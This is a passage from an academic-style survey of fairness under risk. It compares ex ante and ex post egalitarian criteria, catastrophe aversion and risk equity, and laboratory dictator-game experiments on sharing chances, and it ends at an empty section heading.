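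A cleverer formula can't escape the problem entirely. Harsanyi's theorem already implies that a planner who follows expected utility theory and accepts ex ante Pareto must add up people's utilities. The three options allow a shorter argument, which needs only State Dominance, ex ante Pareto and impartiality:

1. The toss gives each person an expected 0.5, so by ex ante Pareto it is better than giving each of them 0.49 for certain.
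2. However the coin lands, one person has 1 and the other has 0. By State Dominance, the toss is exactly as good as the named victim.
3. So it is better for one person to have everything and the other nothing than for each to have 0.49.

We could replace 0.49 with any number below 0.5. A planner who accepts both principles therefore can't give up even a tiny amount of total well-being to close the widest possible gap between two people.

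*Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* (Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber, 2015) cites several other proofs that the two principles conflict with a concern for the worse off, even without expected utility theory. These proofs assume that the value of an outcome depends only on what people end up with, not on what might have happened.

Hayashi and Lombardi (2016), in *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs*, describe a related result. Suppose that more is always better, and that a planner can rank changes to one person's prospect without looking at anyone else's, and changes to one state without looking at the other states. Her ranking must then come from adding up a number for each person in each state. If she also treats all people alike and all states alike, all three options are equally good.

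Anyone who wants to rank the three options must therefore weaken State Dominance, weaken ex ante Pareto, or let what might have happened affect the value of an outcome.

### A quadratic function of people's prospects

Epstein and Segal keep ex ante Pareto and give up State Dominance. If uᵢ is person i's expected utility, their social welfare function has the form

W = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ + Σᵢ bᵢuᵢ,

where the a's and b's are constants. A simple example for two people is W = u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂. The named victim then scores 1, while the coin toss and common fate both score 1.25. A biased coin that gives one person a two-thirds chance scores about 1.22.

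The formula follows from two axioms about lotteries, together with expected utility theory for individuals, continuity and a strong form of ex ante Pareto. The first axiom, randomization preference, is that if society is indifferent between two options but some people prefer one and some the other, an even chance of each is better than either option. The second, mixture symmetry, is that if options A and B are equally good, a lottery with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B is as good as one with those chances reversed. Epstein and Segal argue that if society is indifferent, the competing claims must balance, so caring which side had the better odds would be inconsistent.

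Mixture symmetry is weaker than the independence axiom, but it is stronger than it looks. It rules out our square-root measure, for example. Applied to prospects, that measure gives 0.25 both to giving person 1 the whole good and to giving each person 0.25. A lottery with a two-thirds chance of the first option and a one-third chance of the second gives the two people expected well-being of 0.75 and about 0.08, which scores 0.33. Reversing the chances gives them 0.5 and about 0.17, which scores 0.31. Mixture symmetry implies that these lotteries are equally good. Few people will have a firm view about that, so it seems a weak reason to reject every formula that isn't quadratic.

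A natural version of the axiom for three equally good options would let us swap the probabilities of any two while the third stays fixed. Epstein and Segal have to reject this version because it implies that lotteries have no value. They reply that a third option can break the symmetry between the other two. This is true if the third option resembles one of them, but the reply makes the original axiom look less like a plain requirement of even-handedness.

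The function can't give the ranking we wanted. It depends only on people's expected utilities, so it always ranks common fate and the coin toss equally.

### Weighted mixes

Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty*, argue that we have to analyse inequality and uncertainty together. They suggest a weighted average of an ex ante score and an ex post score, both based on the Gini index, a standard measure of income inequality. For two people, the corresponding measure of welfare gives three quarters of the weight to whoever has less and one quarter to whoever has more. If one has 1 and the other has 0, the result is 0.25, so the three options score the same as they do with square roots.

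In the Gini version, an ex ante egalitarian gives the extra weight to whoever has the worse prospect, and that person keeps it in every state. An ex post egalitarian gives it to whoever is worse off in each state, so in the coin toss it goes to person 2 on heads and person 1 on tails.

Both are what Ben-Porath and his colleagues call min-of-means functionals. The planner starts with a set of weightings of people and states, calculates the average under each, and takes the lowest. This resembles a theory of choice under unknown probabilities, in which a cautious person judges a gamble by the least favourable probabilities she thinks possible.

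Gajdos and Maurin (2004), in *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities*, doubt that a planner has to follow that theory. They ask instead what conditions any reasonable ranking of uncertain incomes should satisfy. Their main axiom applies only when the ex ante and ex post judgements agree. If one option is at least as good as another in every state and gives everyone at least as good a prospect, it is at least as good overall. If it is also strictly better in some state or for some person, it is strictly better overall.

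This modest principle already rules out both pure views. Consider three options:

- giving both people 0.5 for certain
- tossing the coin
- giving both people 0.25 for certain

Giving both people 0.5 for certain must be better than the toss, because it offers the same expected well-being and a better outcome in both states, though an ex ante egalitarian ranks the two equally. The toss must be better than giving both people 0.25 for certain, because it gives both a better prospect and its outcome is as good in both states on our measure. An ex post egalitarian would rank these two options equally.

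Gajdos and Maurin add further axioms, including one that multiplying all incomes by the same number never changes the ranking. They admit this axiom is doubtful when people need a minimum income to survive. They then prove that whenever the ex ante and ex post scores differ, the overall score must lie strictly between them. The coin toss must therefore score more than 0.25 and less than 0.5. The axioms don't determine the exact score, and the weights on the two scores can change from one case to another.

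Kota Saito's 2013 model of the preferences of individuals who care about fairness also weighs equality of opportunity against equality of outcome. Chew and Sagi (2012), in *An inequality measure for stochastic allocations*, add a quadratic term to a Gini measure to reflect how closely people's fates are correlated. Their measure can favour a shared destiny, and it can also favour lotteries over fixed but unfair allocations. According to Fleurbaey and colleagues, mixed criteria typically violate both State Dominance and ex ante Pareto, as the equal mix does.

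### Following people's prospects only when they share a fate

Fleurbaey keeps State Dominance and restricts ex ante Pareto. His criterion, the expected equally distributed equivalent, is

V = p₁e(outcome in state 1) + p₂e(outcome in state 2) + …,

where the p's are the probabilities of the states. With our square-root measure, this is the ex post score in the first table.

He derives it from State Dominance and two limited Pareto principles. One covers choices without risk, and the other, Pareto for equal risk, covers risks that leave everyone equally well off in every state, as common fate does. We first replace the outcome in each state with one in which everybody has that outcome's equally distributed equivalent. The new outcome is just as good in every state, so by State Dominance the whole prospect is just as good. Everyone now faces the same risk, so by Pareto for equal risk we can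 rank prospects by each person's expected well-being.

Fleurbaey's criterion avoids a problem for prioritarians who add up the square roots of people's final well-being. Suppose two people will end up equally well off whatever happens, and they can choose between a certain well-being of 0.3 each and an even chance of 1 or 0. Each expects 0.5 from the gamble. But the average square root is 0.5 for the gamble and about 0.55 for the certain 0.3, so the prioritarian would make them take the 0.3. Fleurbaey objects that a concern about inequality can't justify overruling people when no inequality can arise. His criterion scores the gamble at 0.5 and the certain option at 0.3, so it favors the gamble.

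He has to explain why we should respect people's prospects in this case but not when one of them will win and the other lose. Ex ante Pareto needs some restriction when people disagree about probabilities. Hayashi and Lombardi give an example from Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues in which Amy and Bob are about to fight a duel and each is sure of winning. Both expect to gain, so under ex ante Pareto we should let them fight, although one of them must be wrong.

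Nobody makes a mistake like this about a fair coin. Fleurbaey relies on the argument from full information in that case, since the planner would learn only who wins and who loses by seeing the coin land. Under common fate, the planner doesn't know whether the outcome will be good or terrible, so she has no better information than the people themselves.

This is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but it also makes the coin irrelevant, because the toss and the named victim both score 0.25. Like Broome, Fleurbaey would put the value of a fair draw into the description of the outcomes before applying the formula, but he doesn't say how.

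### The well-being of the dead

Fleurbaey's criterion has another drawback. Suppose Ann can either have 4 for certain or take an even chance of 9 or 0. Bob died long ago, so Ann can't affect how well his life went. But if we count him as part of the population, the score of her gamble still depends on how well it went.

| Value of Bob's life | Ann takes 4 for certain | Ann gambles | Better option |
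|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.125 | Gamble |
| 4 | 4 | 3.625 | Certain 4 |

It seems absurd that a planner should have to study history to tell whether Ann may take a risk. But if she leaves out the dead, her ranking of the same policies might change whenever somebody dies, which Fleurbaey calls a "deep rationality failure".

He also shows that the problem is hard to fix. Suppose we add the principle that when some people share a risk equally and no one else is affected, we should follow the expected well-being of those at risk. Together with State Dominance, this principle leads back to a weighted sum of utilities.

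| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gambles alone | Ann 4.01, Bob 2 | Ann 0.01, Bob 2 |
| Nobody gambles | Both 2 | Both 2 |
| Both share a gamble | Both 2.99 | Both 0.99 |

If Ann gambles alone, her expected well-being rises from 2 to 2.01 and Bob is unaffected, so this is better than nobody gambling. If both share a gamble, each expects only 1.99, so this is worse than nobody gambling. Ann gambling alone is therefore better than the shared gamble. But an egalitarian will prefer the shared gamble in both states, because it removes a large gap in well-being while lowering the total by 0.03. Under State Dominance, Ann's gamble then cannot be ranked higher.

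This result is stronger than Harsanyi's in one respect. Critics can no longer object that ex ante Pareto ignores certain losers, because everyone who takes the risk will gain or lose together.

Replacing the square roots with Gini weights can limit the damage. Fleurbaey proves that we must use a measure of this kind if we want continuity, equal treatment, and respect for people's expected well-being whenever a risk can't change who is better off than whom. Suppose Bob's life is worth 10. Ann is then worse off than Bob whatever happens, so she has a weight of three quarters in both states, and the planner lets her gamble because 4.5 is more than 4. With square roots, the planner would have stopped her. But if Bob's life is worth 4, Ann could end up better or worse off than him, and even a planner using Gini weights would make her take the certain 4.

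People have applied the approach despite these difficulties. In *Fair management of social risk*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016) give a general method for extending judgements about riskless distributions to risky ones, and use it to study unemployment benefits and catastrophic climate change.

### Letting earlier prospects count afterwards

Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber try to supply what the ex post approach left out. They let a person's final welfare depend on what might have happened to them, as well as on what did. In their main example, final welfare depends on

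λ × (final well-being) + (1 − λ) × (expected well-being),

where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is ½, the winner of the coin toss has an adjusted welfare of 0.75 and the loser has 0.25. With a named victim, the adjusted figures are still 1 and 0. Under common fate, both people have 0.75 or both have 0.25.

If we apply the square-root measure to these figures in each state and then average, common fate scores 0.5, the toss 0.47 and the named victim 0.25. This is the ranking we wanted. State Dominance now supports the toss, as it does with Broome's redescribed outcomes.

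The adjustment is odd, though. The winner of the toss counts as worse off than a patient who received the kidney without a toss, although both are alive and equally healthy. The loser also counts as having a quarter of a full life, although he is dead. We might accept such a figure if a chance is a good in itself. It is harder to accept if the point of the toss was to treat both patients with respect, because there is no reason why respect for the loser should make the winner worse off.

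To avoid the problem of the dead, Fleurbaey and colleagues also require that a choice not depend on the well-being of people who face no risk and are unaffected by the choice. Together with their other axioms, this leaves two families of formulas. One is the additive family, whose formulas sum a number for each person in each state. If an additive formula also agrees with people's expected well-being when everyone shares the same fate, it can depend only on people's prospects, so it ranks common fate and the toss equally again.

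The other family uses exponential functions and can rank all three options. In one version for two people, we add 1 to each person's adjusted welfare, multiply the two results, take the square root, and average over the states. Common fate then scores 1.5, the toss 1.48 and the named victim 1.41. When Ann gambles, Bob's welfare level multiplies the scores of all her options by the same number, so it can't affect which option is better.

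But Bob's mere presence still affects what Ann is allowed to do. A planner who uses this version will stop Ann from exchanging a certain 4.4 for an even chance of 9 or 0 if Bob faces no risk, but will let them both make that exchange if either both get 9 or both get 0. The formula also breaks down for people whose well-being falls below a certain level. Fleurbaey and colleagues conclude that none of the candidates is fully satisfactory, and that an egalitarian must choose between "irrationality, paternalism, non-separability".

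Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *Accounting for ex ante fairness in ex post welfare assessment*, presented two further ways to add fairness of chances to an ex post criterion. Their paper, which they described as work in progress, concerns people's resources instead of their well-being. Both methods keep Pareto for equal risk. One multiplies the ex post score by a factor that falls below 1 when people's expectations are unequal. With square roots, this lowers the score of the named victim case from 0.25 to about 0.24. The other gives more weight, after the event, to people who had worse prospects. With weights proportional to 1/(1 + expected resources), the named victim case scores 0.11. Under both methods, the coin toss stays at 0.25 and common fate at 0.5.

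The two methods differ on whether to redistribute between people who end up equal. Suppose two farmers both harvest ten sacks of grain, although one could have expected fifteen and the other only five. If the planner gives extra weight to people with worse prospects, she should move some grain to the farmer who expected five. If she only multiplies the total by a factor for unequal expectations, she should leave the harvests alone. Bardier and colleagues present compensation for worse prospects as a stronger principle of fairness. But the farmer who would receive the grain has already harvested twice what he could have expected, while the other has harvested a third less, so it isn't clear that fairness requires the transfer.

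### People with different attitudes to risk

All these formulas require a figure for how well off each person is, which can be hard to find when people differ in their attitudes to risk. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, describe a conflict that arises before anyone compares distributions. Stefánsson's Ann and Bell illustrate it if Ann prefers the even gamble between 30 and 70 to a certain 50 and Bell prefers the 50.

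1. If we respect Ann's preferences, she is better off with the gamble than with 50.
2. If attitudes to risk don't matter when there is no risk, Ann with 50 is exactly as well off as Bell with 50.
3. If we respect Bell's preferences, she is better off with 50 than with the gamble.
4. So Ann with the gamble is better off than Bell with the gamble.

But if they face the same gamble, they end up with the same amount as each other in every state, and so are equally well off in every state. By the reasoning behind State Dominance, they should also be equally well off beforehand.

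An ex ante egalitarian faces this conflict most directly, because she has to say whether two people with the same gamble have equal prospects. She can say that Ann's prospect is better because Ann likes it more, or she can ignore one woman's preferences. She could also count Ann and Bell as unequally well off when each has 50, but it would be strange to take money from one of them because of how she feels about gambles that nobody is offering her.

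### How much each kind of equality should count

A planner who accepts a weighted mix despite its drawbacks still has to choose the weight. The axioms of Gajdos and Maurin require only that it be more than 0 and less than 1. She might do better to look at what each weight commits her to.

Let w be the weight on the ex post score. With our square-root measure, the coin toss scores 0.5 − 0.25w. A common fate with a survival chance of q scores q, so we can calculate how low q must fall before the planner prefers the toss, which saves one person for certain. If tossing the coin uses up part of the good, as in Bradley and Stefánsson's example, we can also calculate how little the winner must receive before the planner prefers to give a full life to person 1 without a toss.

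| Weight on outcomes | Lowest survival chance she accepts under common fate | Expected deaths at that chance | Smallest prize she would toss for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 44% | 1.125 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 25% | 1.5 | 1 |

With equal weights, she would accept almost a 62.5 per cent chance that both people die rather than save only one of them. She would also toss a coin even if the winner got only a little more than two thirds of a full life. Most people who like the ranking in the first table will think she gives up far too much in both cases, and anyone who mainly wants to avoid losing everybody will reject the first trade-off.

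Changing the weight can't solve this, because reducing one sacrifice increases the other. The problem comes from the measure of inequality. If we raise each person's well-being to the power 0.9 instead of taking its square root, and reverse this after averaging, one life and one death are worth about 0.46 instead of 0.25. With equal weights, the planner then accepts common fate only if the survival chance is at least 48 per cent, and gives up at most about 4 per cent of the good to toss a coin. Common fate still ranks above the toss, and the toss above the named victim.

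The measure can also matter more than the weight in ordinary policy. In an example from Gajdos and Maurin, everyone in a country earns $1,000 a month. If the planner allows international trade, workers in one sector still earn $1,000, but workers in an equally large sector earn $1,500 if foreign demand is strong and $600 if it is weak. Suppose strong and weak demand are equally likely. With the square-root measure, trade is worth about $1,025 ex ante and $1,012 ex post, so the planner allows it however she weights the two. If she cares only about the worse-off sector, trade is worth $1,000 ex ante and $800 ex post, so she forbids it if she gives any weight to outcomes.

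## Risks that kill everyone or no one

All the formulas that distinguish the three ways of losing one life in two rank common fate first, because it equalizes both outcomes and chances. If people live or die together in every state, their chances of dying must be equal too. The coin toss shows that equal chances don't guarantee equal outcomes. A common-fate risk is therefore the most equal risk when only survival is at stake and each life counts the same.

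This seems to count in its favour when two people are at risk, but it is less clear that it should when the risk threatens a whole community or everyone alive.

### One expected death among a hundred

Suppose 100 people face one of three risks. Under common fate, there is a 1 per cent chance that a disaster kills them all. Under random death, a fair draw picks one person to die. Under named death, one person whom we can already identify will die. The expected number of deaths is one in each case. The scores below count a life as 1 and a death as 0, and use the square-root measure from the previous section.

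| | Each person's chance of death | Number of deaths | Ex ante score | Ex post score | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fate | 1% | 0 or 100 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Random death | 1% | 1 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.985 |
| Named death | 100% for one, 0% for the rest | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.980 |

An ex ante egalitarian objects only to the named death, while the other two planners put common fate first and would even accept more expected deaths to get it. A planner who judges only by outcomes would accept almost a 2 per cent chance of losing all 100 people, which is nearly two expected deaths, rather than let one person die for certain. If she raises well-being to the power 0.9 instead of taking square roots, she would still accept a chance of about 1.1 per cent.

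Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define catastrophe aversion as a preference for the risk whose possible death tolls are less spread out, when the expected number of deaths is the same. Someone with this preference ranks a 1 per cent chance that all 100 people in a group die below the certain death of one of them. For example, a planner might count the harm of d deaths as d². One certain death then scores 1, and the 1 per cent chance of 100 deaths scores 0.01 × 10,000, or 100. The certain death scores 1 whether the victim is named in advance or chosen at random, so the planner is indifferent between the two unless she also cares about people's chances.

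### Keeney's conflict

Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that catastrophe aversion conflicts with another attractive idea, which he called risk equity. Risk equity is the principle that, if people face independent risks of death and the expected number of deaths is fixed, it is better for their chances of dying to be more equal. Keeney assumed that the planner follows expected utility theory and cares only about how many people die.

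Two people are enough to show the conflict. Under separate tosses, each person has their own coin and dies if it lands tails.

| | No deaths | One death | Two deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named victim | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate tosses | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Common fate | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Write u(0), u(1) and u(2) for the value of no deaths, one death and two deaths.

1. By risk equity, separate tosses are better than the named victim, so ¼u(0) + ½u(1) + ¼u(2) is more than u(1).
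2. Subtracting ½u(1) from both sides and doubling, we find that ½u(0) + ½u(2) is more than u(1).
3. So an even chance of two deaths or none is better than one certain death, which is what catastrophe aversion denies.

Fleurbaey (2006), in *Assessing risky social decisions*, gives another way to see this. To get from the first row of the table to the second, we subtract 1/2 from the probability of one death and add 1/4 to the probability of each other outcome. The same change takes us from the second row to the third. A planner who follows expected utility theory must value the change equally both times, so if she welcomes the first step, she must also welcome the second.

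If everyone in the group of 100 faces an independent 1 per cent risk of death, instead of one named person dying, there is a 37 per cent chance that nobody dies and a 26 per cent chance that two or more people do. Anyone who prefers this because it spreads the risk also accepts some chance of more deaths.

The conflict depends on the planner looking only at the number of deaths. She can't prefer a fair coin toss to a named victim, because exactly one person dies either way. Suppose she instead counts d deaths as d² and adds 0.7 times the square of the gap between the two people's chances of dying. The gap is 1 for the named victim and 0 for the other options, so the coin toss has an expected harm of 1, separate tosses 1.5, the named victim 1.7 and common fate 2. Under this measure, making independent risks more equal always lowers the harm for a given expected number of deaths. Independent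 chances of 90 and 10 per cent give an expected harm of about 1.63, between separate tosses and the named victim. She therefore satisfies risk equity and still prefers one certain death to an even chance of two deaths or none, although she violates State Dominance by preferring the toss to the named victim. Fleurbaey notes that Broome used Diamond's argument in 1982 to question whether expected utility theory was suitable for discussing this kind of fairness. Fishburn's *Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (1984) asks which of six equity axioms for two people can hold together, with and without expected utility theory.

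Wanting equal outcomes conflicts with wanting to avoid catastrophe, but wanting equal chances doesn't by itself. In *Evaluating life or death prospects*, Luc Bovens and Fleurbaey classify both kinds of judgement, starting with two people whose risks are independent. If an impartial planner judges only by outcomes, her preference depends on how bad the second death is compared with the first. If it is less bad, she prefers a shared fate. If it is equally bad, she considers only the expected number of deaths, as a utilitarian does. If it is worse, she is averse to catastrophe.

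When the risks are independent, the first of these planners will also want equal chances. If one person has a 90 per cent chance of dying and the other 10 per cent, the chance that exactly one dies is 82 per cent. If each has a 50 per cent chance, it is 50 per cent. Spreading the risk evenly makes a shared fate more likely, which helps explain why ex ante and ex post aims are easier to combine when only life and death are at stake. For the same reason, the planner who is averse to catastrophe will want to concentrate the whole risk on one person.

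### When one disaster threatens many people

Independent risks are a poor model of most catastrophes, because a hurricane or an industrial accident threatens many people at once. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) extends Keeney's analysis to such risks. Its example has eight equally likely states. Person 1 dies in four of them and person 2 in two, and their risks are independent. We then equalise their chances, so that each dies in three states. The effect on the chance that both die depends on which states those are.

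| | Person 1's chance of death | Person 2's chance of death | Chance that both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4/8 | 2/8 | 1/8 |
| After, with no shared states | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| After, with one shared state | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| After, with every state shared | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

Equalising chances can therefore make a risk less catastrophic, more catastrophic or neither. Bernard and colleagues prove that for two people, equalising chances always makes the risk more catastrophic if it also increases the correlation between their deaths. They also show that when each person's chance of dying is fixed, a higher correlation is the same thing as a more catastrophic risk.

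A regulator can equalise chances and avoid catastrophe by giving everyone the same risk while keeping their fates separate. But she can't also equalise outcomes. Under a common-fate risk, where either everyone dies or no one does, the correlation between deaths is as high as it can be, so this is the most catastrophic way to give each person a 1 per cent chance of death.

### Whether the fear of catastrophe is a mistake

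Fleurbaey's own criterion, the expected equally distributed equivalent, rules out catastrophe aversion because it ranks risks as the people themselves would whenever they all share the same fate. If each of the 100 people would accept a 1 per cent chance of death for some benefit, and all would live or die together, then under this criterion the planner should accept the risk on their behalf.

Fleurbaey suspects that the fear of catastrophe rests on an illusion. He thinks it is obvious that, for a group of n people, a 1/n chance that everyone gains $10 is fairer than giving $10 to one person for certain. By symmetry, a 1/n chance that everyone loses $10 should be better than one person losing $10 for certain. Since an early death is only a larger loss, he thinks we should probably judge it the same way.

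The last step is the weakest, because 100 people who each lose $10 carry on much as before, whereas if 100 people die, there may be nobody left to look after their children or run their town. Fleurbaey himself allows that we might give up egalitarianism for very large losses and try to minimize the number of people who suffer them, as in triage. For instance, we might think it less bad for one person to die painfully than for two to die without pain. This makes catastrophe aversion consistent with a concern for equality in smaller matters, but it requires some way to decide which losses count as large.

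Many reasons for and against sharing a fate have nothing to do with equality. Rheinberger and Treich quote Thomas Schelling's example of a family of four who must fly when one of four aircraft is defective and nobody knows which. Each person's chance of survival is the same however they divide themselves, but flying together nearly eliminates the risk of bereavement. Gajdos and colleagues mention the belief that death is easier to face in company, which might be a reason to send soldiers on patrol in groups. By contrast, the US president and vice president travel separately so that one crash can't kill them both.

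We can test how much these reasons matter by varying who the 100 people are. A 1 per cent chance of losing them all doesn't seem much worse than one certain death if they are strangers scattered across a continent, but it seems much worse if they are the last speakers of a language. Each person's prospects, and the equality between people, could be the same in both cases.

Cass Sunstein makes a similar point in a passage that Rheinberger and Treich quote. He compares a one in a million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200 deaths. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he would give priority to the first, because losing about two thirds of the US population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. This is plausible if most of the extra harm falls on survivors. The same reasoning can't explain why extinction would be worse still,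 since extinction leaves no survivors. Schelling's argument also has strange implications here, because a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody bereaved.

### Equality among the dead

The levelling-down objection challenges the egalitarian's side of the comparison. After the random death, 99 people are still alive. If they died too, the inequality would disappear, but nobody would be better off. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that this would be an improvement in one respect, though terrible overall. Parfit, who named the objection, and many others since have found it hard to see any respect in which it would be better.

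How far this weakens the case for common fate depends on what we take it to show. Compared with the random death, common fate kills 99 more people in one state out of 100. In each of the other 99, it removes the inequality by saving one person, so there is no levelling down. If we take the point to show only that equality is not an improvement when everyone dies, common fate loses just a hundredth of its egalitarian advantage, compared with half in the original two-person case.

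But the objection may instead show that inequality isn't bad in itself, in which case common fate has no advantage. Saving one life in 99 states exactly balances losing 99 lives in the other, so we are indifferent, as utilitarians and prioritarians are.

An egalitarian can answer that equality is valuable only when someone gains from it. Equality then has no value when everyone dies, so the egalitarian doesn't have to praise a massacre. The common-fate risk keeps most of its advantage, but that advantage comes only from the outcomes in which everyone lives.

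### People who would never be born

Extinction also prevents the existence of everyone who would have lived later. Fleurbaey accepts this as a good reason to fear catastrophe. Suppose one person's death prevents q other people from ever existing. If n is the whole population, n deaths prevent many more than q × n people from existing, so it may be reasonable to prefer one certain death to a 1/n chance that everyone dies.

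Suppose the 100 people are an isolated community that would have 9,900 descendants over its history, and that one death now wouldn't change that number. Suppose we also include the descendants in the population and count never existing as 0, like death. One certain death then leaves 9,999 lives out of 10,000 and scores about 0.9998 on the square-root measure, while common fate still scores 0.99. The measure now ranks common fate last, although it favoured common fate when we counted only the living.

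Fleurbaey says that the fixed population in his theory should include future generations where they are relevant, and that the worry about them is then no objection to following people's prospects when everyone shares the same fate. This works if a disaster harms later generations who will exist anyway. It is harder to apply to extinction, where the risk is that those people will never exist. His 2006 paper set aside decisions that affect whether people exist, because they raise separate problems. A view about equality doesn't determine whether to include future people. If we include them, as the example does, we have to treat never being born as a loss like death, and many philosophers deny that it is a loss to anyone. If we leave them out, we have to treat extinction as nothing more than the deaths of those now alive.

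Even if we ignore future people, the egalitarian ranking has consequences that few would accept. Suppose a pandemic will kill 80 million of the world's eight billion people, and the only way to stop it carries a 1.5 per cent chance of killing everyone. A planner who judges outcomes by the square-root measure scores the pandemic at 0.980 and the remedy at 0.985. She would therefore choose the remedy, although it raises expected deaths from 80 million to 120 million.

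She has a reason based on equality, because the pandemic would kill some people and spare others. She would have no such reason if the alternative were that everyone lives. People also share the same fate when everyone is certain to survive, so a 1 per cent chance of extinction is no more equal than no chance at all, or than certain extinction. Equality of fate therefore can't by itself justify an extinction risk. Anyone defending such a risk has to appeal to what people stand to gain from it or to the harm it would prevent.

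## How people judge chances and outcomes in experiments

Many arguments about fair chances rely on what most people would think, for instance that a hospital with only one kidney should toss a coin to decide which of two patients gets it. Economists have tested judgements like this in laboratory experiments with small sums of real money, to find out whether people accept an equal chance of getting something as a substitute for an equal share of it.

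Someone who gives another person a chance of winning may care about that person's chances or about what that person ends up with. She may also want to look fair while keeping the prize. Experimenters try to separate these motives by changing how a draw works without changing anyone's expected winnings, or by changing who finds out what she chose.

### Accepting the result of a draw

In *Fair Procedures* (2005), Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels argue that fair procedures and fair allocations are distinct but linked ideas. Their working paper, *Fair procedures. Evidence from games involving lotteries* (2006), describes two games in which players could refuse an offer.

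In the first game, two players both gain if they agree, but each prefers a different agreement. One makes a proposal and the other accepts or rejects it. The experimenters added either an unbiased division or an unbiased draw to the first player's possible proposals. The pattern of acceptances and rejections was similar whether they added the division or the draw.

In the second game, a random draw determined the offer. Players accepted a lopsided offer more readily when the draw was unbiased than when it was biased. This is hard to explain if people care only about outcomes, because the offer was equally lopsided either way. Anger at a greedy proposer doesn't explain it well either, since the proposer didn't choose the offer.

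People can accept losing a fair draw without thinking that their chance of winning made up for the loss. They may simply feel that nobody has slighted them, as we would expect if lotteries are a way of showing respect.

### Sharing money and sharing chances

Other experiments use a dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, decides how to divide something with another player who has no say. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010), in *‘Give me a chance!’ An experiment in social decision under risk*, ran such games in Amsterdam with 128 people, mostly undergraduates. (Le Lec includes the paper in *Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale* (2019).) Each dictator had ten tokens to divide. When the prize was €20 for both players, a token could have any of three meanings:

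- €2 for certain
- a 10 per cent chance of €20, with a separate draw for each player, so that both or neither might win
- a 10 per cent chance of €20 in a single draw that exactly one player would win

In other rounds the prizes were €30 for one player and €10 for the other. Each dictator made nine choices, and the experimenters paid out on one of them.

The single draw is the crucial case because one player will get €20 and the other nothing, whatever the dictator does. If she judges only by outcomes, and even slightly prefers winning to losing, she should keep every token. If she judges only by prospects, she should give as many tokens as in the separate draws. If she also measures prospects by expected winnings, she should give the same number when each token is worth a sure amount of money.

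In *Dictating the Risk* (2012, journal version 2013), Brock, Lange and Ozbay used similar games with 152 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. Each of the 76 dictators had 100 tokens, and each token was worth either 10 cents or a 1 per cent chance of $10. The experimenters again paid out on one choice.

| What a token gives | Average share given in Amsterdam, by the 35 dictators who shared money | Average share given in Maryland, by all 76 dictators |
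|---|---|---|
| Money for certain | 24% | 21% |
| A chance in separate draws | 20% | 16% |
| A chance in a single draw | 13% | 18% |

The purely ex post view predicts behavior poorly in both places. In Maryland, 33 of the 76 dictators gave away some of their chance in the single draw, even though this could only replace one unequal outcome with another that was worse for them.

The Amsterdam results also count against the purely ex ante view, because dictators gave less in the single draw than in the separate ones. The top figure in that column is somewhat inflated, since Krawczyk and Le Lec selected these 35 people for having shared money in at least one round, but that doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of draw. The differences also appear among all the dictators when the prizes are equal, though they are less clear when the prizes are unequal.

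In Maryland, the averages in the three rows don't differ significantly, but this seems to give ex ante egalitarians only weak support because the sample is small. Brock and colleagues estimate that dictators gave 2.8 fewer tokens in the single draw than in the ordinary game, with a standard error of 3.4. So the true difference could easily be a fall of nine tokens, nearly half of what people gave in the ordinary game, or a rise of three.

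Few people in either experiment gave the other player an equal chance. Only 12 of the Maryland dictators split the chances in the single draw evenly, compared with 17 who split the money evenly. The Amsterdam dictators in the table kept an 87 per cent chance of winning for themselves. They evidently thought the other player should have some chance, but the chance they gave was well short of Diamond's fair shake.

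### Testing a mixed criterion

Could a weighted mix of ex ante and ex post concerns explain these choices? Brock and colleagues work out the prediction using a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. It starts with a person's own payoff and subtracts α times any amount by which she is behind the other person, or β times any amount by which she is ahead. The dictator applies it to expected payoffs and also to final payoffs, giving weight γ to the final ones. In the single draw, each token she gives away, up to half of them, then changes her score by

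(2 − γ)β − γα − 1.

This is the same for every token, so she should give either nothing or exactly half. If α is 1 and β is 0.8, she will split the chances equally when γ is less than one third and keep everything when γ is greater.

Of the 33 dictators who gave something in the single draw, 12 gave half, 15 gave less and 6 gave more. The formula therefore fails for most of those who shared. A curved measure of inequality, like the square-root measure in earlier sections, can allow for gifts between nothing and half, so the problem is with one simple mix rather than mixing in general.

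An average can also suggest mixed views when few individuals hold them. Krawczyk and Le Lec sorted their 35 sharers by how they chose across the games. They classed 32 per cent as clearly ex ante, because these dictators kept nearly the same number of tokens in both kinds of draw, and 15 per cent as clearly ex post, because these dictators gave almost nothing in the single draw. Another 25 per cent fitted both descriptions, and 28 per cent fitted neither. The sample is small, with each person accounting for about 3 percentage points, but the spread suggests that no single criterion describes everybody.

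Beaud, Lefebvre and Rosaz (2023), in *Other-Regarding Preferences and Giving Decision in a Risky Environment*, consider a different test, based on risk in the recipient's payoff. Suppose the recipient has €10 for certain in one case and an even chance of €20 or nothing in another. A dictator who compares only expected amounts has no reason to treat these cases differently. But they show that a risk-neutral dictator with a purely ex post view should, in general, respond to how risky the recipient's payoff is.

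### Sharing the risk itself

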